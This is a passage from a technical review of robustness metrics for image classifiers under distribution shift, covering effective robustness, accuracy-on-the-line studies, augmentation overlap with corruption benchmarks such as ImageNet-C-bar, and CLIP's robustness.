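|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger network | 85 | 74.2 | 0 | +5.6 |
| Method A | 70 | 60.0 | +2.5 | −8.6 |
| Method B | 80 | 71.0 | +2.4 | +2.4 |

The larger network is useful, but it is no less sensitive to the shift than expected from its clean accuracy. Method A lowers the model's accuracy on every image set, yet it has the highest effective robustness. Only method B raises shifted accuracy by more than the trend predicts, as a robustness method should.

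### Fitting the baseline

Fitting a baseline for a new test set takes four steps:

1. Collect many models with the same training data and no special robustness method. They should range from weak to strong.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on both test sets, with the same classes in each, and plot one accuracy against the other.
3. Rescale both axes and fit a straight line.
4. Use the line to predict the shifted accuracy of the model in question, convert the prediction back to a percentage, and subtract it from the measured accuracy.

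The model in question should stay out of the fit, since it would pull the line towards itself.

The axes need rescaling because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. The simple ImageNetV2 line predicts a negative accuracy for any model below about 18% on the old images. Taori and colleagues avoid this with the logit function, $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the two ends of the scale. A step from 50% to 60% is then as large as a step from 90% to 93.1%. The baseline becomes

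$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

where expit reverses the logit, and the fit determines $w$ and $b$. Some researchers use the probit function instead. It converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The two usually give similar fits.

The choice between a plain line and a logit line matters most for the strongest models. The classifier built on Meta's DINOv3 has 88.4% clean accuracy and 81.4% accuracy on ImageNetV2. The plain line predicts 77.9% on ImageNetV2, which would mean an effective robustness of 3.5 points. A logit line that agrees with the plain one at clean accuracies of 60% and 80% predicts 80.1%, which would reduce the effective robustness to 1.3 points. Both estimates are uncertain because this classifier is more accurate than any model that Recht and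 colleagues tested, so both lines are extrapolated beyond the data.

Because ImageNetV2 has only 10,000 images, an effective robustness of a few tenths of a percentage point may be due to sampling error. Taori and colleagues drew confidence intervals around each model and around the line, which they refitted on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

### Results from 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. They used only the standard models to set the baseline.

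On most of the natural shifts, the standard models followed the trend closely. The $r^2$ of the fit, which is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for both ObjectNet and one set of video frames. It was 0.83 for a second set of video frames, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. ImageNet-A needed two lines because its trend bends.

Most of the robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness on these datasets. Additional training data helped somewhat, but not reliably. Effective robustness was 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for several networks trained on a billion Instagram images. It was 1.1 points for EfficientNet-L2, which Google trained with 300 million of its own images and which lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 predicted by the trend. A ResNet-101 trained on the same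 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

The number of images alone doesn't seem to explain these gains. When Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, the models became less accurate but stayed on the line. The same happened when they cut the number of classes. But both experiments only removed data from one source, so they can't show what happens when a developer adds images of a different kind or expands the dataset well beyond ImageNet's size.

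The video results show why both effective and relative robustness are needed. In these tests, the baseline predicts a model's accuracy on the worst of several neighbouring frames from its accuracy on a single frame. Networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other, but their average relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50s, was −8.5 and −0.7. Their accuracy fell less between neighbouring frames, mainly because it was lower to start with, and an ordinary ResNet-50 was still right more often on the worst frames.

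ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, is a partial exception to the negative overall result. Effective robustness reached 29.1 points for a model with extra training data, 22.7 points for a network trained against attacks, and 11.2 points for the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix combined. The attack-trained network's relative robustness was only 5.7 points, and the rest of its effective robustness came from its lower clean accuracy, which lowered the baseline. Both measures were still positive, so the study doesn't support a blanket claim that robustness methods fail to help on natural shifts.

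### How widely the trend holds

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested the trend on more datasets in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted accuracies on the probit scale. These are some of the fits:

| Clean data | Shifted data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
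| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored by the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps | New cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Most ordinary training choices move a model along the line rather than above it. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues varied the network size, optimisation settings, training length and share of images used for training, from 1% to 80%. Each time, the models stayed on the original line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by finding similar training images, fell on the same line as modern networks.

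Older theory did not predict anything so regular. It gives bounds of the form

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

where $d(D, D')$ measures how different the two distributions are. If that distance is large, the bound allows a model's shifted accuracy to be almost anything. In the experiments, shifted accuracy was well below clean accuracy and yet almost completely predictable from it.

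### A simple model of the line

Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model in which such a line appears. The model has two classes, each a round cloud of points in a high-dimensional space, with their centres on opposite sides of the origin. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary through the origin, and its accuracy depends only on the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, measured in standard deviations of the cloud. At one standard deviation, the classifier is right 84.1% of the time. The probit function converts an accuracy back into this distance.

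Suppose the shift moves the centres closer together or further apart by a factor $\alpha$, changes the spread of each cloud by a factor $\gamma$, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any direction fixed in advance. The push therefore runs almost parallel to the boundary and hardly changes the distance to it. What remains is the same change of scale for every classifier:

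$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 84.1% clean accuracy has 75.8% accuracy under the shift, and one with 97.7% has 91.9%. The possible deviation from the line shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions.

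The proof covers only linear classifiers and assumes the data form round clouds, which photographs do not. It therefore shows that a line can arise, but doesn't explain why one does for ImageNet. The model is more useful for suggesting when the line should fail. An attacker who knows the classifiers can choose a direction of shift that lowers the accuracy of some much more than others. Extra training data may contain information about the shift, which would let some classifiers rise above the line. The line can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds.

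### Shifts without a clear trend

Gaussian noise is one of the simplest corruptions, but it has one of the worst fits on CIFAR-10. The cloud model can be used to explain why this might happen. Natural images vary far more in some directions than in others, partly because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variation in every direction, so it changes the shape of the cloud as well as its size. Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy may then lose different amounts of accuracy, depending on which directions they rely on.

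Miller and colleagues tested this by making noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images. The $R^2$ rose from 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise to 0.93 with the matched noise, which is good support for the explanation, at least for noise. They also noticed that every corruption had a cleaner trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but did not find out why.

Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset from several hospitals, shows no precise trend. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Pre-training on ImageNet did not make the results more predictable, and strong augmentation reduced the spread without eliminating it.

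One possible cause is that patches from the same tissue slide look alike, so the test set contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by building a test set from many altered copies of a few images, and accuracy under shift varied much more. Doing the same to the training set had a smaller effect.

A single effective-robustness score means little on a dataset like Camelyon17, because a model may score 15 points above a fitted line purely through random variation between training runs. Anyone who reports results on this dataset should train the model several times and publish the full range of scores.

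### When better clean accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that shifted (out-of-distribution, or OOD) accuracy can fall as clean (in-distribution, or ID) accuracy rises. This can happen, they argue, when a model relies on a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that helps with the training data but misleads under the shift. If cows usually stand on grass in the training photographs, a model can gain clean accuracy by looking for grass, and will then do worse on photographs of cows at the beach. On this view, developers can't always expect better clean accuracy to bring better shifted accuracy, as they could if the two followed a tight upward line.

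Teney and colleagues' main experiment used ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17, differing only in their random starting points. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten random seeds for between one and ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 classifiers. For most of the ten networks, the classifiers with higher clean accuracy were less accurate at the new hospital. The pattern was much clearer in a second set of classifiers, trained with a method that pushed them to rely on different features.

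Teney and colleagues think earlier studies did not find these downward trends because they sampled too narrow a range of models. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph, the points formed a vertical band and the trends were no longer visible. The same thing can happen in any study that compares only models trained to their best clean accuracy.

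The evidence from Camelyon17 is somewhat artificial, because clean accuracy varied very little among the ordinary classifiers and the clearest trend came from a training method that few developers use. But Teney and colleagues also tried five other datasets with standard training methods and found inverse correlations on four. In one of the four, a small language model sorted research abstracts by subject, and the test abstracts came from a different period. Another was Waterbirds, which pairs two kinds of bird with two kinds of background and reverses the pairing in the test images, so an inverse correlation there is less surprising. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common such cases are.

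Developers who choose between models by clean accuracy alone can reject the ones that do best under the shift. To avoid choosing a model on the test shift, a developer with data from several sources can use one shifted source to choose the model and a different one for the final test.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) apply the objection to the benchmarks themselves in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift will expose a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and show that when those conditions hold, models with higher ordinary accuracy no longer fall on an upward line of higher accuracy under the shift. A test set with a tight upward line is therefore unsuitable for detecting such reliance. They found that most of the leading datasets for this kind of research have the line, and recommend looking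 for data in which an event such as a pandemic has changed the usual correlations.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what such test sets can miss. Researchers trained a model to find collapsed lungs in chest images, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, so a model that looks for tubes will miss untreated patients. If the test images from another hospital also include tubes, the shortcut still works, and a high score there does not show that the model has learned to recognise the condition.

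This criticism is sound when someone uses a benchmark to claim that a model ignores shortcuts. It applies less to ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues built to measure accuracy on new photographs of the same kind. The lack of a line also doesn't prove that a dataset tests for shortcuts. Miller and colleagues' experiment with near-copies suggests that a test set with too few independent images may lack a line because its scores are noisy. Choosing datasets because they lack a line could therefore select for noise instead of spurious correlations.

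An upward line for a whole test set can also hide a downward one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such parts in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Their program, OODSelect, takes the right and wrong answers of hundreds or thousands of models and looks for a set of test images on which the models with higher clean accuracy do worse. Correlation here runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that shifted accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises:

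- On photographs from a new camera trap, the correlation was 0.89 for all the images and −0.77 for a subset of up to 1,000, about 16% of them. The subset included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared.
- On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 for all 71,433 images and −0.60 for a subset of 55,000.
- On sketches of everyday objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of the 3,929 images.

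A program that searches for a negative correlation may find one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used one group of models to select the images and another to measure the correlation. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a weak one, so ordinary difficulty does not explain the result. Using separate models shows that the pattern holds for new models, but not that it would hold for new images of the same kind, because the program picked individual images, not a rule for recognising them. Among the chest X-rays, one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was somewhat more common in the selected subset than in the full set (68% against 61%), which is a fairly weak clue to the cause.

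A benchmark designer can act on this without the search program. If the test images come with records of scanner, lighting or diagnosis, the designer can easily plot each group separately and check whether the line slopes the same way in all of them.

### Models with different training data

Effective robustness assumes that the same test images are clean, meaning unshifted, for every model. The ImageNet test photographs are clean for a model trained on ImageNet, but they are already a mild shift for one trained on captioned pictures from the web.

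*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of clean test set can reverse which models look more robust. It compares 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the clean test set, and the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when held-out YFCC images were. A model does worse on a clean set that differs from its training data, so the baseline predicts lower accuracy for it under shift, and its actual accuracy looks high by comparison.

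Their remedy is to use both clean test sets at once. In place of a line, they fit a plane:

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two clean sets. When Shi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 models with ImageNet models on the repeated collection CIFAR-10.2, the average error of the baseline's predictions fell from 2.22 points to 0.95, and the average effective robustness of the ImageNet models fell from 3.91 points to 0.56. Most of the ImageNet models' apparent robustness had come from the choice of clean test set. Shi and colleagues report that the large gains of CLIP, which compares images with text descriptions, also shrink under this measure.

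Part of the plane's improvement in fit is automatic, because adding a second predictor to a regression can never worsen its fit to the models it was fitted on, although a fall in error of more than half is hard to dismiss. The labels for the YFCC test images come from a program that matches captions to class names, and some will be wrong. The biggest difficulty is that the method needs a clean test set for each training distribution, and nobody outside the company can build one for a model whose training data are secret.

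Pre-training makes it less clear what counts as "clean" data, even when the final training data are the same. Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the usual line, while those then trained on camera-trap photographs followed a different one. They also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 images without training them on CIFAR-10. These models still lost accuracy on the repeated collections, but less than the trend predicted. Part of the usual drop therefore probably comes from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new images being harder for current models.

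Effective robustness also depends on the stage of training. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* reports that models pre-trained on larger datasets have effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lose it by the end. A claim of effective robustness should therefore specify the clean test set, the pre-training data, the models used to set the baseline, and when training stopped.

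### Recent uses

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same correction to language models. The researchers trained models on one dataset and, at several points during training, recorded their accuracy on that dataset's own test set and on several shifted ones. They used regression to remove the part of each shifted accuracy that clean accuracy predicts, then checked whether the remainders for different shifted test sets were correlated. Without the regression, all the shifted accuracies could rise together simply because the model was getting better at its task.

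In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) used effective robustness to test generative classifiers. An ordinary classifier learns to predict a label from an image, while a generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for the test image. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They add noise to the test image, have the model remove it once for each class, and choose the class with the smallest error. The idea is that a model that must account for the whole image can't stop learning once it has found a shortcut.

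They trained all their models from scratch, so differences in pre-training can't explain the results:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, clean → shifted (%) | Generative classifier, clean → shifted (%) | Generative models compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (is the person blond?) | 92.4 → 50.5 | 91.2 → 69.4 | Above |
| CivilComments (is the comment toxic?) | 90.6 → 53.3 | 79.8 → 61.4 | Above |
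| Camelyon17 | 95.2 → 78.3 | 98.3 → 90.8 | Possibly above |
| Waterbirds | 88.8 → 32.2 | 96.8 → 79.4 | On the same line |
| Satellite images | 51.1 → 27.5 | 62.8 → 35.8 | On the same line |

The shifted score is accuracy on the worst group of examples, except for Camelyon17, where it is accuracy at the new hospital. Ordinary classifiers with the same clean accuracy would be expected to do about as well on Waterbirds, so the 47-point gain there, the largest in the table, is not effective robustness. The generative model gained only 8 points on CivilComments, but that gain does count as effective robustness, because clean accuracy fell by almost 11 points and the trend predicted a lower shifted score.

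The generative model's advantage is smaller against stronger methods. On CelebA, a method that rebalances the classes reached 94.1% clean accuracy and 68.9% on the worst group, half a point below the generative model. Taori and colleagues had already found gains on ImageNet-R from data augmentation and adversarial training, which Li and colleagues overlook when they describe their method as the first algorithmic approach to show effective robustness.

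Li and colleagues looked for the cause in artificial data with one reliable feature, one shortcut and many noise features. A simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while an ordinary classifier needed thousands. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both clean and shifted data. Its advantage therefore depends on the data containing a feature that predicts the label consistently.

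The diffusion version is also very slow because it must process each image several times for every possible class. This is manageable for CelebA's two classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000, and Li and colleagues themselves call the current computing requirements impractically high.

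## Checking for overlap with training augmentations

A model can beat the accuracy trend on corrupted images because its developers trained it on similar-looking images. A small experiment by Mintun and colleagues shows that removing the exact test corruptions from the augmentations may not prevent this.

Mintun and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one basic operation, such as shifting the image or changing its colours. Following a common recipe, they overlaid altered copies of each picture during training. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of them had seen in training. Networks trained with geometric operations did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour operations did no better. The likely reason is that a few overlaid, shifted copies of a school bus look like a bus that moved during the exposure.

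Training on blur-like images is sensible for a camera on a moving vehicle, but the model's motion-blur score is then poor evidence that it will cope with corruptions nobody anticipated.

### How four methods alter training images

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) searches for the image operations that give the best accuracy on clean validation images. The search covered 16 operations, including rotation, shearing, contrast and brightness. The final recipe has 25 pairs of operations and applies a random pair to each training image, with a set probability and strength for each operation. Contrast and brightness are also ImageNet-C corruptions, so researchers often leave them out when training a model for a corruption test.

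Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, started from AutoAugment's operations and removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out a square. They also used no noise or blur. AugMix sends an image through three random chains of one to three operations each, then blends the results with the original:

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the random weights $w_i$ sum to 1. Training also penalizes the network for giving different predictions for the original and two blended versions. The remaining operations include shifting, so AugMix can produce blur-like images even though its list contains no blur.

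Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a random square of the image. Because this overlaps with the three noise corruptions, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, also computed the mCE without those corruptions. For a ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian lowered the full mCE from 75.3 to 71.4 and the mCE without noise corruptions from 76.3 to 73.6. When they combined it with AutoAugment, they left out the contrast operation but acknowledged that other operations might still be correlated with the test corruptions.

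*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which passes each image through an image-to-image neural network, such as one that increases resolution, while randomly zeroing, negating or otherwise changing the network's weights and activations. The resulting distortions have no simple names, so nobody can check them for overlap with a benchmark by comparing two lists of operations.

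### Measuring similarity

Mintun and colleagues needed a way to compare an augmentation with a corruption by its effect on images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation and used its last hidden layer to turn each image into a list of numbers, called features. They then described a transform $t$ by how much it changes those features on average:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_S}\left[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\right]$$

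$\hat{f}(x)$ is the feature list for image $x$, and $D_S$ is a fixed random sample of 100 training images. Two transforms are similar if their values of $f$ are close.

An augmentation method produces many different transforms, so there are several ways to measure its distance from a corruption. Mintun and colleagues use the *minimal sample distance*, or MSD:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A}\left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

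$p_a$ and $p_c$ are the distributions of augmentations and corruptions. $A$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations from $p_a$, and the expectation is an average over 100 random versions of the corruption. The MSD is the distance from the average corruption to the *nearest* augmentation.

The nearest augmentation matters more than the average one. Suppose, as a simplification, that the features were a single number, with impulse noise at 10 and motion blur at 0. If a tenth of the training images have impulse noise and the rest have motion blur, the average augmentation is at 1, 9 away from impulse noise. But the MSD is zero, because some training images have exactly that corruption. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of these two corruptions, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero, so networks can apparently learn a corruption from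 rare examples.

To test whether MSD predicts error more generally, they took five geometric and four colour operations from AugMix's basic set and trained a network with every combination, giving $2^9 = 512$ augmentation schemes. They then compared each network's error on every CIFAR-10-C corruption with its scheme's MSD to that corruption. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and lowest for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

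Most of the overlaps are plausible. Adding solarizing, which inverts the brighter pixels, brought an augmentation scheme closer to impulse noise, and adding sideways shifts brought it closer to motion blur. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions and to frosted-glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels. Lopes and colleagues' noise-free average still includes that blur, so some overlap remains.

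The 512 schemes are all combinations of the same nine operations, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. A further experiment supports the finding more directly. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 transforms from AugMix, ranked them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small subsets. About 100 of the closest transforms were enough to beat ordinary AugMix, which uses about 5 million in a training run, but only by about one percentage point. Using the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points. A broad augmentation method can therefore include many irrelevant transforms without losing much accuracy, as long as a few are similar to the corruption.

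### Building a dissimilar test set

If similarity explains part of a method's gain, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They started with 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online, and kept the images recognizable to people.

The corruptions most distant from those in ImageNet-C tend to be the most damaging, so Mintun and colleagues considered only sets of ten corruptions, at five severities each, on which an ordinary network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. They sampled 100,000 such sets and measured how far each new corruption was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C. The ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance became ImageNet-C-bar. These include checkerboards, concentric sine waves, sparkles and several unusual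 kinds of noise. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection method before looking at the augmentation methods' results, so they could not choose corruptions to make a particular method fail.

These are the error rates for ResNet-50 networks:

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain over baseline, ImageNet-C → C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
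| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 → 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 → 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on the new set. The figures for DeepAugment with AugMix come from a published model with somewhat different training settings, so the estimate of its gain over this baseline is less exact.

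To check that ImageNet-C-bar was not simply harder for better models, Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation, including a network pre-trained on Instagram images and a vision transformer. Three of the five had lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the largest increase was 1.1 points.

The average over ImageNet-C-bar also depends heavily on a few corruptions. One of them, blue-noise sample, is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their distance measure did not capture this similarity. Without blue-noise sample and checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian are almost level with the baseline, at 57.3% and 57.2% error against 57.4%. AugMix still beats the baseline by about 3 points, and DeepAugment with AugMix beats it by nearly 8.

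Some of the robustness from augmentation therefore carries over to unfamiliar corruptions, mainly with methods that produce a wide variety of images. But the gains were much smaller than the ImageNet-C results suggested, and the gain from Patch Gaussian almost disappeared.

### Tuning a method to the benchmark

A score can also be too high because developers used the test corruptions to choose a method's settings, even if the method's augmentations look nothing like those corruptions. Roth and colleagues call the general problem "specification overfitting", improving a chosen metric at the expense of the broader goal or of ordinary performance. They warn that regulation may add to the incentive to do this. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a system meeting the official technical standards complies with the related legal requirements, but the Act gives no guidance on how to improve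 a system that fails a metric.

Lopes and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing Patch Gaussian's settings according to accuracy under Gaussian noise instead of the full benchmark score. This protects only partially, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues introduced ANT in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). They took the noise strengths for their simpler Gaussian-noise baseline from a list inspired by ImageNet-C's noise levels. They argued that ANT had not overfitted to noise because it also helped with the other corruptions. But Laugros and colleagues found that noise overlaps with blur and pixelation, so improvement on those corruptions is weak evidence against overfitting. Mintun and colleagues found that ANT's gain fell from 9.3 points on ImageNet-C to 3.8 on ImageNet-C-bar.

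Mintun and colleagues propose treating the augmentations as a training set and the corruptions as a test set. Both sets are tiny by machine learning standards. Several augmentation methods use about ten basic operations, and ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the corruptions into a validation group for development and a dissimilar test group for the final score. They do not expect ImageNet-C's own four validation corruptions to work well for this, because those resemble the main 15.

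### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers do test on dissimilar corruptions. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on computer-generated images and repainted many of the training images in the style of artworks. They reported accuracy on both the standard corruptions and the C-bar version for CIFAR-10:

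| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Random erasing | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Random erasing and noise | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 74.6 | 80.3 |
| Siedel and colleagues' method, with erasing and noise | 92.4 | 86.5 |

Siedel and colleagues excluded from training every type of noise that appears in the test sets. Even so, adding noise to random erasing raised accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10-C but only 3 on CIFAR-10-C-bar, as one would expect if training on one type of noise improves accuracy on similar types.

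Random erasing, which covers part of the image, shows the opposite pattern, with a gain of about 1 point on CIFAR-10-C and 8 on the C-bar version. This is probably because some C-bar corruptions, such as the checkerboard, also hide parts of the image. The same may be true of CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture over another. C-bar is therefore not a neutral test for every method, and "dissimilar" has to mean dissimilar to the augmentations in question. Siedel and colleagues reported the best of three training runs, so their scores are probably slightly high.

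A smaller gain on C-bar than on ImageNet-C does not prove that augmentation caused the difference. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) improved robustness by freezing a network's early layers partway through training. For MobileNetV2, a small network, this lowered the mCE by 3.0 on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C but by only 0.5 on the matching C-bar set, even though their basic training recipe deliberately left out advanced augmentations such as AugMix. The results also vary between networks. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues' other method helped ResNet-50 more on ImageNet-C but VGG-19 more on ImageNet-C-bar.

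*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also warns about overfitting to particular corruptions and uses ImageNet-C-bar. But many augmentation papers use only the standard corruptions, including *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025), *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025), *S²-FracMix* (2026) and *MoireDB* (2025). MoireDB's augmentation uses images of interference fringes, which look rather like the concentric sine waves in ImageNet-C-bar, so a fair test of MoireDB would need other corruptions.

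In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) trained with Gaussian or impulse noise, then tested on ImageNet-C, which contains both. Their results on the renditions in ImageNet-R are better evidence of wider robustness. *ODF-Net* (2026) tests only on the standard corruptions, but its networks were trained without corruption augmentation, so this kind of overlap is unlikely to explain its gains.

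### Auditing a claimed gain

1. List everything the training program does to images, including the default crops and colour changes and any blending of copies. A paper that follows the usual disclosure rule will already provide most of this.
2. Remove exact matches with the test corruptions. Then look at a large sample of augmented images beside the corrupted ones, because combinations of operations can create effects that no single operation has.
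3. Compare the model with a baseline that has the same architecture and training schedule, one corruption at a time. If most of the gain is on corruptions that resemble the augmentations, overlap is a likely cause. MSD can help here, and collecting the augmentation features took Mintun and colleagues no more than about an hour on one graphics processor. It works poorly for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.
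4. Choose new corruptions that differ from both the augmentations and the original test set. Set their severities so that the baseline has about the same average error on both sets.
5. Test both models on the new set and calculate the share of the gain that remains:

$$R = \frac{E'_{\text{baseline}} - E'_{\text{method}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{method}}}$$

$E$ is the error on the original corruptions and $E'$ is the error on the new ones. In Mintun and colleagues' results, $R$ is about 0.60 for AugMix and 0.13 for Patch Gaussian. $R$ is unreliable when the gain on the original corruptions is small, so it helps to report both gains too, averaged over several training runs.

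6. Run a few models that do not use the augmentation on both sets. If they also do worse on the new corruptions, the new set may just be harder.
7. Find out which corruptions the developers used to choose the method's settings. Setting aside some of the *images* does not help if the corruptions are the same. If the developers have already used ImageNet-C-bar for tuning, run the final test on corruptions they have not used.

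## Checking for overlap with web-scale training data

A training set of several hundred million web images may already contain the shift that a benchmark is supposed to test. Developers can list the augmentations they use, but nobody can look through that many images.

Most research on this problem has used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and moves mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, a tester writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a school bus", and picks the class whose text embedding is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

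CLIP looked much more robust than earlier models. It lost only about 6 points on ImageNetV2, half the usual drop, and did well on sketches and paintings. But sketches are a shift only relative to ImageNet, whose annotators avoided them. Sketches and blurred, noisy or heavily compressed photographs are all common on the web, so CLIP may have seen many of them in training.

### What made CLIP robust

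In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, where the images came from, the captions, the texts used at test time, and the training objective. They ruled out the number of images because Taori and colleagues, among others, had already found that it doesn't change effective robustness (accuracy above the usual trend).

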